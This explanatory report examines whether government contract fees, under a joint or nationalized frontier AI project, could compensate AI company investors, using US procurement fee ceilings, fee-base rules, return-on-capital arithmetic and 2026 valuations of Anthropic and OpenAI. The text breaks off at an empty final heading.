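# Could contract fees compensate the investors of frontier AI companies for giving up commercial returns?

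## What would it mean for an AI company to build frontier models for a fee?

A frontier AI company, or lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. Private investors pay for the chips, data centres and researchers, and in return they own part of a business that sells access to the models. They value the leading companies at around a trillion dollars or more because they expect those sales to bring in large profits for many years.

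Some researchers and commentators expect or want governments to take over frontier AI development. Their plans usually involve a joint project, a national or international effort led by government that would do all or most of this work. Few of them imagine civil servants training the models. AI companies already employ the people who know how to do it, so the government would hire those companies, much as it hires Lockheed Martin to build fighter aircraft. The companies would earn a fee instead of profits from a product.

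### From owning a product to earning a fee

Governments often buy new and uncertain technology through cost-reimbursement contracts. The government and the contractor agree on the work, an estimate of its cost, and a fee. As the work goes on, the contractor bills the government for salaries, materials, computing and overheads. Auditors check the bills against rules about which costs count, and the government pays the costs they allow plus the fee. Under a fixed-price contract, a contractor loses money if the work costs more than planned. Cost reimbursement moves most of that risk to the government, and without it few companies would agree to develop something nobody has built before. In return, the contractor accepts a modest fee, usually a few percent of cost. On $100 billion of allowed costs, a 5% fee would come to $5 billion.

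The table compares the two positions.

| | Company selling its own models | Contractor to a joint project |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the capital | Shareholders and lenders | The project |
| Who owns the finished model | The company | The project |
| Who sells it | The company | The project, or companies it licenses |
| Who keeps the profit | Shareholders | The project; the contractor keeps its fee |
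| Who pays if costs overrun | Shareholders | The project, for costs its auditors allow |

The right-hand column shows a simple case. A government can also let a contractor keep its patents or sell a civilian version of what it builds, and these rights may be worth more than the fee.

Frontier AI also differs from a fighter aircraft in that private investors have already paid for most of what a joint project would want to use. *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security through Collaborative Contracts* (2025) describes AI as unlike any other defence technology in this respect, because the private sector drives its progress and private investment far exceeds public investment. The five technology firms with the largest research budgets spent $130 billion between them in 2020, well before the current boom. A fee calculated on future costs pays a company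 for future work, so it would match what investors have already put in, or the profits they were hoping for, only by coincidence.

### The proposals

In January 2026, the philosopher William MacAskill set out one of the more concrete plans in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a note published by the research organisation Forethought that he describes as work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. His model is Intelsat, the satellite organisation that the United States and other countries founded in the 1960s. The United States and eight allies would found the project, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Members would agree to ban frontier training runs outside the project. But under the draft treaty in his appendix, a member could permit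 a training run that used more than 10^27 computing operations if the project approved the run and could verify that the resulting model would not meaningfully automate AI research.

The project would then contract the development work to one or more companies (MacAskill's examples are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind). It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen, partly to make the work attractive to companies. The project would own the resulting models. Choosing a contractor and letting a private company commercialise the models would each require a two-thirds vote. The note doesn't give a figure for the contractor's fee, and it includes no payment to shareholders of companies whose frontier training the members had banned. Companies could buy non-voting shares in the project, but that would be a new investment and wouldn't compensate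 people who already own shares in AI companies.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what should happen if the US government brings AGI development under its direct control. In a footnote, Hastings-Woodhouse discusses a possible legal route, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which allows the executive to compel companies to accept contracts for national defence and to control the distribution of essential supplies. By taking all the necessary computing power for its own project, the government might in effect ban outside training without passing a ban or formally nationalizing any company. She adds that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. Her seven recommendations cover matters such as reporting, pauses, oversight and auditing, but not paying investors, who would have most reason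 to complain if a contract were compelled.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a US-led allied public-private partnership in which profit has a larger place. Belfield compares it with the Joint Strike Fighter programme, in which one lead contractor works with subcontractors from several participating countries. The partnership would begin with a pilot and grow in stages. It would use chip allocation rather than a ban to draw in the remaining private developers. Makers of the most advanced chips would sell them preferentially, and perhaps at some point exclusively, to the partnership. Developers outside it could still train smaller models or build on the partnership's models.

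Belfield rejects nationalization, arguing that buying the companies at market rates would cost trillions and that expropriating them would meet strong legal and political opposition. He also notes that much of the pay at AI companies comes as equity, so executives' wealth depends on capturing value from frontier AI. He concludes that companies must be "able to profit" if the government wants willing partners. He leaves the amount of profit, and the activities it would come from, to the agreements that companies and allied governments would reach before joining, so either a small fee or a large share of sales would satisfy his condition.

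Government control may also arrive without a founding treaty or a single project, through "soft nationalization", the gradual growth of state control over privately owned companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an analysis from mid-2026, describes the likely American path in stages, from mandatory reporting, through government permission for certain training runs and releases, to classified development and priority access for the state. The companies would come to resemble the defence industry, with private owners and public dependence. The article lists compensation among the questions that a direct takeover would raise, but leaves it open. It says less about who bears the cost when the state only delays a product, although it reports one such delay, a temporary, government-directed restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model that the company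 had judged ready for release. Under soft nationalization, shareholders keep their claim on profits but lose some control over when those profits arrive.

Other writers treat the companies' consent as a formality, or do without it. In *IV. The Project*, part of Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading labs will merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) under government leadership while Congress appropriates trillions for chips and power. The most extreme proposal is Ackerman's (2026) *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, an opinion column whose subtitle offers the owners "$20 and bus fare". That is a clear answer on price, which most of the detailed plans don't give.

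### When would a company accept?

What incentives would make companies willing to join a centralized project is an open research question, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists it as one, under the heading of carrots and sticks. Economics has a simple way to state the problem. A company's outside option is what it and its investors would earn if they refused the contract. The participation constraint is the condition that the offer be worth at least that much. If the offer falls short, a company that is free to refuse will do so. In symbols:

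*F* + *S* ≥ *R*

Here *F* is the present value of the fees the company expects, minus any costs the government does not reimburse. *S* is the value of side benefits. *R* is the value of refusing the offer (the outside option). All three are estimates about an uncertain future, so two investors can disagree about whether the same offer passes.

The side benefits could be substantial. In Belfield's plan, the US government would secure land, permits and energy for the partnership and provide a high level of security. Licensed companies could adapt the finished models and sell access to them. Forethought's note adds very large orders of chips and help with the zoning and energy problems that now hold up data centres. But a benefit counts towards *S* only if the company can use it for itself. Cheap electricity is worth little to the contractor's shareholders if the project owns both the data centre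 and the model being trained there.

A government can satisfy the inequality by raising the left side (offering more) or lowering the right side (making refusal worse). To use invented numbers, a company might be worth $1.5 trillion as a commercial business, while the fees on offer are worth $50 billion and the side benefits $100 billion. If the company is free to carry on as before, it refuses, because $150 billion is far less than its business is worth. But if the government bans private frontier training, and what remains of the business (older models, smaller models, consulting) is worth $100 billion, the company signs, because the same offer is now worth more than refusing.

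Its investors have still lost $1.35 trillion. A company can therefore accept a fee that is far too small to compensate its owners, so showing that companies would sign a contract doesn't show that it would cover their owners' losses. This matters for nearly every proposal above, because a legal ban, a compelled contract and an exclusive allocation of chips all work at least partly by reducing *R*.

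A joint project might also hire only one of the companies. The others would still suffer the fall in *R*, and their shareholders would receive none of the fee, however generous it was. If several companies compete for the contract after a ban, they have reason to bid the fee down towards the little they would now get by refusing the contract.

When a government compels a company to accept a contract, the participation constraint still measures how much the company loses by being unable to refuse, and so how hard it is likely to fight in court. Belfield gives the risk of lengthy lawsuits as one reason to prefer willing partners. There is also a practical reason: a government can order a company to perform a contract much more easily than it can order the company's best researchers to stay.

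### Six more months of testing

Money also affects how carefully people work. Anyone who gains or loses by testing longer, delaying a release or reporting a problem has a safety incentive, and changing how they are paid usually changes that incentive. The following example illustrates the comparison with invented numbers.

Suppose a company is worth $1.5 trillion and earns $80 billion of revenue and $40 billion of profit a year. Its engineers ask for six more months to test a new model before release. The company would lose $40 billion of revenue and $20 billion of profit by waiting, but the testing would cut the chance of a business-ending accident from 3% to 1%. Such an accident would also cost people outside the company $5 trillion.

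Testing removes two percentage points of risk, which is worth $30 billion in expected value to shareholders (two percent of $1.5 trillion). The delay costs them $20 billion, so they come out $10 billion ahead and favour testing even if they disregard the rest of the world. Outsiders gain $100 billion (two percent of $5 trillion).

Now add a competitor that would use the six months to win customers, and suppose that this costs the shareholders a further $30 billion.

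| Effect of the delay, in billions of invented dollars | No rival | With a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Profit forgone during the delay | −20 | −20 |
| Business lost to the rival | 0 | −30 |
| Smaller chance of losing the company | +30 | +30 |
| **Shareholders' total** | **+10** | **−20** |
| Outsiders' gain from the smaller risk | +100 | +100 |

The shareholders now oppose the delay. Society still gains $80 billion after subtracting their loss from the outsiders' gain, or $110 billion if the rival's $30 billion is also counted as a gain. These estimates leave out customers, who would wait six months for a better model, and assume that the rival's own model is no more dangerous than it would have been without the delay. If the rival rushed out an untested model, outsiders would benefit less.

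Even without a rival, shareholders support testing only while the delay costs them less than $30 billion. The example assumes that $20 billion of costs disappear along with the $40 billion of revenue, but a real company would go on paying for most of its chips and staff. If none of those costs stopped, the delay would cost shareholders $40 billion and they would oppose it. A pension fund that owns a slice of the whole economy, however, might favour testing in both columns, because it is one of the outsiders as well as a shareholder.

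Belfield argues that market competition, shareholders and limited cash reserves all push AI companies to release systems quickly, and that companies do not have to bear the risks they impose on others. The example illustrates the second point, since the accident would do $6.5 trillion of damage and shareholders would bear less than a quarter of it. It gives less support to the claim that shareholders push for speed, because they wanted the testing until a rival appeared. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* also argues that competition gives projects incentives to move fast, which could be strong enough to make them neglect safety. A joint project with an effective ban on outside training would remove some of this pressure whatever it paid its contractors, though rivals in countries that had not joined would remain.

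Asking whether the recipient gains from haste, loses from an accident, and controls the decision helps to predict what any form of payment would do. An ordinary shareholder gains $20 billion from haste in the simple case and $50 billion with a rival. The shareholder also loses from an accident, but never more than the shares are worth, and controls the decision only through a board of directors.

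A contractor on a plain fee, fixed in advance, by contrast, gains little from haste unless other work is waiting, because the government reimburses its costs during the six months. In an accident it would lose the remaining fees and its reputation, perhaps worth a few tens of billions of dollars, compared with the $1.5 trillion the shareholders stood to lose. Somebody else would also decide whether to release the model. Forethought's draft treaty requires a two-thirds vote for deployment. Hastings-Woodhouse would have a board of technical experts approve each major step by a supermajority, after the technical teams had made the case that the step was safe.

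The contractor's incentives would still matter once the government held the vote, because the board would base its decisions on tests run by the contractor's employees. Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the technical teams working directly with the models will be the first to know of a danger. Her report therefore recommends that even junior technical staff have the authority to halt a training run at once, and that contractors have the same formal channels for dissent as government employees.

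## How much do government contracts pay above cost?

US law caps the fee on cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, the kind a joint project would probably use. The government reimburses the contractor's costs and adds a fee, which the two sides agree in dollars before work starts. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *15.404-4 Profit* (2026), part of the main rulebook for federal purchasing, lists three ceilings.

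| Type of work | Ceiling |
|---|---|
| Experimental, developmental or research work | Fee of 15% of the contract's estimated cost |
| Architect-engineer services for public works or utilities | Total price of the designs, 6% of the estimated construction cost |
| Other cost-plus-fixed-fee work | Fee of 10% of the contract's estimated cost |

Training a new frontier model would presumably count as experimental or developmental work, so the 15% ceiling would apply. Running a finished model for government departments looks more like an ordinary service, which has a 10% ceiling. The 6% limit applies to a designer's whole bill rather than just the profit, and would matter mainly if the project commissioned designs for its own data centres.

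The government has been rewriting this rulebook, but the *FAR Overhaul* text keeps all three percentage ceilings and moves them from section 15.404-4 to section 15.404-9. Both section numbers are in use for now, because agencies are adopting the new text through temporary departures from the old one until formal rulemaking is complete. The rewrite could not have removed the ceilings, since Congress put them in statute, in the U.S. Code's *Cost contracts* section for defence agencies and a matching section for civilian ones. The overhauled profit section omits the older text's warning to officials that extremely low profits motivate contractors poorly.

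### Why the fee may not rise automatically with cost

Both statutes also ban "cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost" contracts, under which the fee is a percentage of what the contractor actually spends. Officials often describe a fixed fee as a percentage too, but they calculate the fee once, from the estimated cost, and the dollar amount then stays the same.

Suppose the two sides estimate that a job will cost $1 billion and agree on a 5% fee, or $50 million, but the job ends up costing $1.5 billion. Under a fixed fee the contractor still gets $50 million, which is now 3.3% of cost. Under the banned arrangement it would get 5% of the actual cost, or $75 million, so overspending would earn it an extra $25 million. This incentive to overspend would be a particular problem in AI development, where a company can nearly always find a use for more computing power.

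A fixed fee doesn't remove the problem completely, since a larger cost estimate still supports a larger fee, and so does work added later. When a change is small and similar to the original job, officials may apply the original fee rate to it. In the testing example, if the government treats the six extra months as an overrun on the original job, the contractor recovers its costs but earns no more fee. If the government treats them as additional work costing, say, $10 billion, a 5% rate would add $500 million to the fee. A project that wanted thorough testing could therefore order it as separate work, at the risk of paying for some tests it didn't need.

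### What contractors earn in practice

Officials set a target fee below the ceilings. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, they should allow more profit for difficult work, a good record on earlier contracts, and greater risk of cost overruns. A cost-plus-fixed-fee contractor that supplies only an agreed amount of effort carries the least cost risk, which lowers its fee. Officials may also allow more for relevant development that the contractor carried out without government help. An AI company could cite its years of privately funded research, though any extra fee would still have to fit under the ceiling.

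The Defense Department's 2023 contract finance study is its first thorough look at the subject since 1985. Federal News Network reported that University of Virginia researchers found operating margins at defence companies of 7% to 9% in 2000–2009 and 11% to 13% in the following decade. These margins are profit as a share of sales, which include both cost and profit. As a share of cost alone, profit in the later decade was roughly 12% to 15%.

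These margins are only a weak guide to the fee an AI contractor could expect, because they cover whole companies, including their fixed-price work, on which a company that keeps its costs down can earn well above the target. The study also did little to examine how the government negotiates profit, and HSToday quotes its acknowledgment that profit policy "was not significantly assessed". A 1986 report by GAO, the audit agency of Congress, includes a more relevant figure. It discussed Pentagon data in which officials' profit targets averaged 12.3% of total cost.

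Britain publishes the profit rates it negotiates on defence contracts awarded without competition. According to the *Annual qualifying defence contract statistics*, the average was 9.78% for contracts that entered the regime in 2024/25, and individual rates ran from 6.2% to 15.1%. Most of these contracts use firm prices, so the companies take on more risk than a cost-reimbursed AI contractor would.

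The closest existing model for a joint project is probably the American nuclear weapons laboratories. The government owns and funds them, and a private company hires the staff and manages the work. These companies earn much less. Lawrence Livermore's contractor received about $46.6 million of a possible $51.1 million for the 2025 fiscal year, according to Tri-Valley CAREs' *What NNSA's FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report Tells Us About Lawrence Livermore*, an analysis by a local group critical of the laboratory. If Livermore's costs were $3 billion, a round number for illustration, the fee would be about 1.6% of cost. The fee would be 5% only if Livermore's costs were about $930 million. Sandia, a larger sister laboratory, had more than six times that in funding the same year, $5.8 billion, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *By the Numbers* (2026).

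Small fees are nothing new at these laboratories. Sandia's previous contractor earned $27.1 million in fiscal 2012, according to NNSA's *Sandia National Laboratories* page. (NNSA, the National Nuclear Security Administration, oversees the laboratories for the Energy Department.)

Livermore's fee is an award fee, which depends on a yearly evaluation. The government publishes goals in advance, grades the contractor against them, and pays a share of the available money based on the grade. A joint project could grade its contractor on safety in the same way. However, the sums at stake are modest. Livermore's contractor lost about $4.5 million for its shortcomings in 2025. NNSA's *LLNL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) noted some unresolved security issues that year. Grades also tend to be high. Los Alamos's contractor scored 91% for 2024 (Robbins, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2024 Award Fee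 Determination*, 2024), and Sandia's got 97.5% of its possible fee in 2012. Keeping the contract may matter more to these companies than a few points on a grade, because losing it would cost them every later year's fee. Livermore's contractor recently received an extension without competing for it.

### A small fee can be a high return

A fee of a few percent isn't necessarily a poor return for investors, because it is a percentage of what the government spends, not of what they have invested. According to IDA (2013), a research institute that advises the Defense Department, a contractor's profit is its fee minus the expenses the government won't reimburse, and the value of that profit to shareholders depends on how much of their money the contract ties up.

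Take a contract with $1 billion of yearly costs and a 5% fee. The government owns the plant and pays each bill within 30 days. If the contractor spends evenly through the year, it has about $82 million of its own money tied up at any moment while it waits for payment. Suppose it has another $18 million in offices and equipment, making $100 million in all. Its return, before tax and unreimbursed expenses, is

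return on capital = fee ÷ contractor's capital = $50 million ÷ $100 million = 50%

The contractor's return depends heavily on who supplies the capital and how fast the government pays. If payment took 90 days, the contractor would have about $265 million tied up and its return would fall to 19%. If it had to provide a $900 million data centre, the same $50 million would be a 5% return on $1 billion.

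Contractors' actual returns fit this arithmetic. In an early study of 74 large defence contractors, GAO found an average pre-tax return on equity of 21.1% on their defence sales, close to the 22.9% they earned on commercial sales. GAO attributed this mainly to the capital that the government supplied through early payments, reimbursement, equipment and buildings. The University of Virginia researchers similarly found that in recent decades defence companies have had lower margins than commercial ones, but have needed so few assets that they earned more per dollar of assets. The government now pays its large contractors' invoices within 30 days, and on some contracts it has paid up to 90% of the price before delivery.

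*Defense Industry Crying Wolf on Its Finances*, by POGO, a watchdog group that thinks defence profits are too high, uses the same study to describe the industry less favourably. It reports that defence companies beat commercial ones on eight of nine financial measures while investing a shrinking share of their cash. Between 2000 and 2019, the ten largest contractors cut their spending on independent research from about 52% of the cash available for it to 33%, and the industry paid out more to shareholders. An AI company on similar terms might well do the same, and the joint project would then have to finance research that investors pay for today.

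A 50% return is also much less generous than it looks, because the contract uses only $100 million of the company's capital, to cover a month's unpaid bills. Shareholders receive $50 million a year however much they paid for their shares, and investors in frontier AI have paid for a claim on commercial profits.

### Which costs earn a fee?

The fee base, meaning the costs on which officials calculate the fee, can matter as much as the percentage. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, officials start from the government's estimate of the contract's cost and subtract equipment that the contractor buys for the job and charges directly to the contract. They also subtract the "facilities capital cost of money", an imputed interest charge that compensates a contractor for the capital in its own buildings and machines.

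The fee is calculated on salaries, overheads, materials and subcontracts, but the rate can differ between them. For purchases and subcontracts, officials consider how much technical and managerial effort the contractor puts in, so a contractor earns little for placing a routine order and more for managing a difficult supplier.

These rules affect a modest part of the bill in most defence research, but they could affect most of it in AI. Servers that a company buys for a project would probably count as equipment. To use invented numbers, suppose a joint project spends $100 billion in a year, with $70 billion going to chips and other equipment, $10 billion to rented cloud computing, and $20 billion to staff and everything else.

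| Costs that earn the fee | Fee base | Fee at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All costs | $100 billion | $5 billion |
| All except purchased equipment | $30 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Staff and other costs only | $20 billion | $1 billion |

The company would gain far more by negotiating to include computing in the fee base than by negotiating a higher rate. Raising the fee from 5% to 7% on the narrowest base adds $400 million, while moving from the narrowest base to the widest adds $4 billion.

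The government could reasonably argue that the company should earn no return on the chips because it has no money invested in them. The government is paying for them and taking the risk that they become obsolete. The company could reasonably answer that getting hundreds of thousands of chips to work together on one training run is among the hardest parts of the job. A sensible compromise might pay a fee for designing and operating the computing cluster, but not on the price of the chips.

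The outcome would also affect whether much larger training runs would attract companies, as MacAskill hopes. If purchased chips earn no fee, most of the extra spending would go to the chip makers, and the contractor's fee would grow much less than the project's budget.

The rules might also give the company a reason to rent computing even where buying chips would be cheaper for the government, if rented computing earns a fee and purchased chips don't. The company could instead buy the chips with its own money and bill the government for their depreciation, the yearly loss in their value, which is an ordinary cost and can earn a fee. But if it spent $70 billion on chips and wrote them off over five years, it would bill $14 billion a year, and a 5% fee on that would be $700 million, or 1% of its investment. The company would want the imputed interest charge as well, and would probably still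 prefer the government to buy the chips.

The statutory ceiling applies to the contract's whole estimated cost apart from the fee, a wider base than officials use for their target. The Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation's *915.404-4000 Profit*, for instance, adds the imputed interest charge back when calculating the maximum. As the rules are worded, the invented project could legally pay up to $15 billion, half of its $30 billion fee base. If the government bought the chips and lent them to the contractor, the contract's cost would exclude them, and the maximum would fall to $4.5 billion.

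### Contracts outside the ceilings

The statutory percentage ceilings apply to cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, and a government that wanted to pay more could avoid them in several ways. The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Federal Procurement Contracts* lists four other kinds of cost-reimbursement contract, including the award-fee type the laboratories use and the incentive-fee type, whose fee depends on performance measures such as final cost.

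Under a fixed-price contract, the company agrees to a price and keeps whatever it doesn't spend. If it agrees to do a job for $1.1 billion and finishes it for $800 million, it makes $300 million, or 37.5% of cost, without breaking any fee ceiling. An executive order of April 2026 made fixed-price contracts the government's default. For large contracts of most other kinds, the head of the agency must now approve a written justification, but *Agency Implementation of Executive Order 14402* (Rhodes, Tenaglia and colleagues, 2026) exempts research and development from that requirement. The government can therefore still choose cost reimbursement for frontier AI, and has a safety reason to do so. Under a fixed price, the contractor would have to pay for six more months of testing out of its own money, and could increase its profit by skipping tests.

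The government can also buy a commercial product at a market price. When officials don't negotiate the price based on the seller's costs, the rules don't require them to consider the seller's profit. An AI company can earn its normal commercial margin by selling the government access to a model it also sells to businesses. This works better for existing products than for a secret model built for one customer, and it would be hard to do once private frontier development had stopped.

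Congress has allowed certain agencies to fund research and prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the usual procurement rules, including the percentage ceilings on fees. The Pentagon has already used them with AI companies. The parties can negotiate most of the terms themselves, including payments, patent ownership and rights to later sales. The agency still has to find the money and defend the terms to Congress.

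Congress could also change the ceilings or exempt the project from them. It has loosened the 6% limit on design work before. The Energy Department is exempt from that limit for functions it inherited from the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency that ran the American nuclear programme after the Second World War. In 2024 the Department of Defense raised the limit to 10% for the Army, Navy and Air Force. A clause about fees would be a small addition to a law founding a national AI project, which would already be long and expensive.

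An international body could avoid these rules if a treaty gave it its own budget and purchasing rules, as in MacAskill's Intelsat-style plan. US procurement law would then bind it only if the treaty required it or if an American agency signed the contracts on its behalf. The body's members would have to agree on how much to pay contractors, and those with no AI companies of their own would have little reason to pay other countries' shareholders more than it took to get the work done.

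## What do investors expect to earn, and how far short would a fee fall?

In November 2026, Anthropic became the first major developer of frontier AI models to list its shares on a stock exchange, selling them at $83 each. At that price, its existing shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). The fully diluted valuation, which adds the shares the company owes under stock options and similar rights, was about $1.5 trillion. The larger figure better indicates what investors could lose to a joint project, because people who are owed shares also expect part of the profits.

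The share price moved a lot in the first week. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17, which valued the company at $1.8 trillion fully diluted, by The Paypers' count. They then fell to a low of under $74, Mint's *Anthropic’s Stock Sparks Rare Divide Inside One Wall Street Firm* reports. By 26 November they had recovered to about $80.50, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic's slide tests Wall Street's lofty bets on future AI profits* (2026).

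### Revenue, costs and commitments

Anthropic's revenue grew from $4.6 billion in the whole of 2025 to almost $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. By the end of October, its sales were running at $81 billion a year. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter but an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* puts third-quarter operating costs at $17.5 billion, which comes to about $70 billion a year.

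More than half of this money goes on computing, and the company has promised to buy much more. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that the company's amended prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, lists $895.4 billion of spending commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. More than $70 billion falls due within 12 months, about half of the total by 2030, and the rest by 2045, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Goel's *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* notes that the company warns it must make many of these payments even if demand falls short.

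Two of the largest shareholders, Amazon and Google, also supply that computing. After the offering, Amazon owned 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Neither has a vote. The seven founders own about 10% of the company, but a special share gives them 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes a trust that can elect most of the board and whose members have no financial stake. The shareholders with the most money to lose from a government contract would therefore have little say in whether the company signed it.

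OpenAI is still private, so its valuation comes from funding rounds. By 12 November it had raised $15 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *OpenAI Raises $15 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026), which credits CNBC. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company had first sought a valuation of $1.4 trillion. The two companies are together valued at $2.75 trillion.

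### What a $1.5 trillion price implies

Investors will pay $1.5 trillion for a company only if they expect a return that makes up for the risk. If their cost of capital is 10%, they need $150 billion a year. They can receive it as profit paid out to them or as a rise in the value of their shares. The usual formula combines the two:

value = next year's payout ÷ (cost of capital − yearly growth of the payout)

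If investors expect to earn 10% a year, a payout of $150 billion a year that never grows is worth $150 billion ÷ 0.10, or $1.5 trillion. A payout that starts at $75 billion and grows by 5% a year is worth the same, because $75 billion ÷ (0.10 − 0.05) is $1.5 trillion. Investors then get $75 billion in cash in the first year, and their shares gain another $75 billion. If a company pays out nothing, the whole return has to come from growth in its value, so a company that started at $1.5 trillion would have to be worth about $3.9 trillion after ten years.

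The 10% rate is close to the 9.74% cost of capital that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, used to value Anthropic at $1.475 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO mega valuation*. He assumed revenue of $1 trillion by 2036 and an operating margin of 27.5%, which imply an operating profit of $275 billion that year. The research firm New Street predicted revenue of about $500 billion in 2030, according to *Anthropic Aktie*, a German survey of analysts' forecasts. PitchBook (2026) calculated that even Anthropic's earlier valuation of $965 billion required revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030.

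A valuation is therefore a forecast that buyers have backed with money. A company doesn't owe its shareholders any particular return. Damodaran's scenarios range from $4.04 trillion down to minus $373 billion, and in the lowest one the company wouldn't survive.

Investors have paid Anthropic about $259 billion, or 17% of the valuation. It had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus*. The shares it sold in November, including a $26 billion private sale, brought in roughly another $118 billion before fees. Investors bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering, about 6% of the fully diluted total, according to Anthropic's (2026) closing announcement. The valuation is higher than the amount paid in because the market applies the price of those shares to all the others.

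Early investors paid especially little for what they now own. Spark Capital invested $777 million for a stake reportedly worth $7 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The Japanese investment company SoftBank also has a paper gain on OpenAI. Its $54.6 billion investment was worth an estimated $99.6 billion at the end of September, according to Observer's *How SoftBank Group Chairman and CEO Masayoshi Son Paid* (2026). A member of the public who bought Anthropic shares at $111.50 on the first morning has no earlier gain to absorb a fall in the share price.

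### The fee next to the valuation

Suppose a joint project hires a company worth $1.5 trillion, whose investors need to earn $150 billion a year, or 10% of its value. If the project reimburses $60 billion of costs a year, somewhat less than Anthropic now spends, a 5% fee would pay $3 billion a year. A 15% fee, the legal ceiling for research and development, would pay $9 billion.

A fairer comparison would allow for risk. A fee from the government is safer than the profits of an AI company, so investors would accept a lower return on it and pay more for each dollar. For a level payment that lasts for ever, the formula above becomes the yearly payment divided by the cost of capital:

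at 10%: $3 billion ÷ 0.10 = $30 billion

at 5%: $3 billion ÷ 0.05 = $60 billion

The fee is worth 2% to 4% of the valuation, and the higher figure is probably too high. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose from 4.75% to 5.29% during September 2026 (Damodaran, 2026, *Stock Prices, Earnings and Cashflows*). A contractor's fee can't be safer than those bonds, because the government can end the contract, so investors would want a return of more than 5%. Both figures also leave out the tax on the fee and the expenses that the government won't reimburse.

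A fee of $150 billion a year on $60 billion of costs would be 250% of cost. At the ordinary fee rate of 5% of cost, the project would have to spend $3 trillion a year to generate that much. The fee could be smaller if investors considered it as safe as a government bond and accepted a 5% return. A level payment of $75 billion a year would then be worth $1.5 trillion, but it would still be 125% of cost.

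### How large would the project have to be?

These results assume a project about the size of one company today. A project that spent $1 trillion a year and paid a 15% fee would reach $150 billion. It would spend more each year than Anthropic has committed to spend in total through 2045. But AI spending has grown quickly, and a fee that lasts for decades could grow with it. The table shows what different contracts would be worth to one company that received the whole fee.

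| Contract | Yearly fee ($ billion) | Value at 10% ($ billion) | Value at 5% ($ billion) | Share of $1.5 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of $60 billion, for ever | 3 | 30 | 60 | 2–4% |
| The same, for ten years only | 3 | 18 | 23 | 1–2% |
| The same for ever, with no fee on computing | 1.4 | 14 | 27 | 1–2% |
| 15% of $60 billion, for ever | 9 | 90 | 180 | 6–12% |
| 5%, with costs growing 50% a year for five years, then level | 3, rising to 23 | 169 | 390 | 11–26% |
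| 15%, with the same growth | 9, rising to 68 | 508 | 1,170 | 34–78% |
| 15% of $600 billion, for ever | 90 | 900 | 1,800 | 60–120% |
| 15% of $1 trillion, for ever | 150 | 1,500 | 3,000 | 100–200% |

A ten-year contract is worth little more than half as much as a permanent one with the same annual fee at a 10% discount rate, and well under half at 5%. To be worth $1.5 trillion, a ten-year contract would have to pay about $244 billion a year at 10%, or $194 billion at 5%. A government can rarely promise payments for longer than ten years, since later legislatures decide whether to continue them.

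The fee could shrink further if it didn't cover every cost. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express. That implies a total of about $18.8 billion, or 54% of all its operating costs. At that share, if the government paid no fee on computing, as it pays none on equipment bought for a contract, a 5% fee on $60 billion of costs would fall from $3 billion to about $1.4 billion. However, Anthropic rents most of its computing, and rental charges can earn a fee.

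The assumption most favourable to the fee is that costs grow. If they grew by half each year for five years, they would reach $456 billion a year, and a 15% fee would be worth a third of the valuation at 10% and more than three quarters at 5%. The 5% rate is hard to defend in this case, because a fee is as safe as a bond only if the spending behind it is safe. Investors would have to believe that the government would keep spending $456 billion a year on AI indefinitely.

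The $600 billion case applies the top of MacAskill's range, a tenfold increase in training runs, to all of a company's costs, though training is only part of them. Shareholders might come close to breaking even with the highest legal fee, a permanent contract and a single contractor. If there were several contractors, the project would have to divide the fee among them. To earn 10%, the owners of Anthropic and OpenAI together need $275 billion a year, so even a 15% fee on $1 trillion, or $150 billion, would give them only a little over half.

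Paying investors isn't a good reason for a project to spend $1 trillion a year on AI, though it might have other good reasons. If the government wanted investors to have $150 billion, it could pay them directly. To pay them that much through a 15% fee, it would first have to spend $1 trillion on other things.

### If the price is too high

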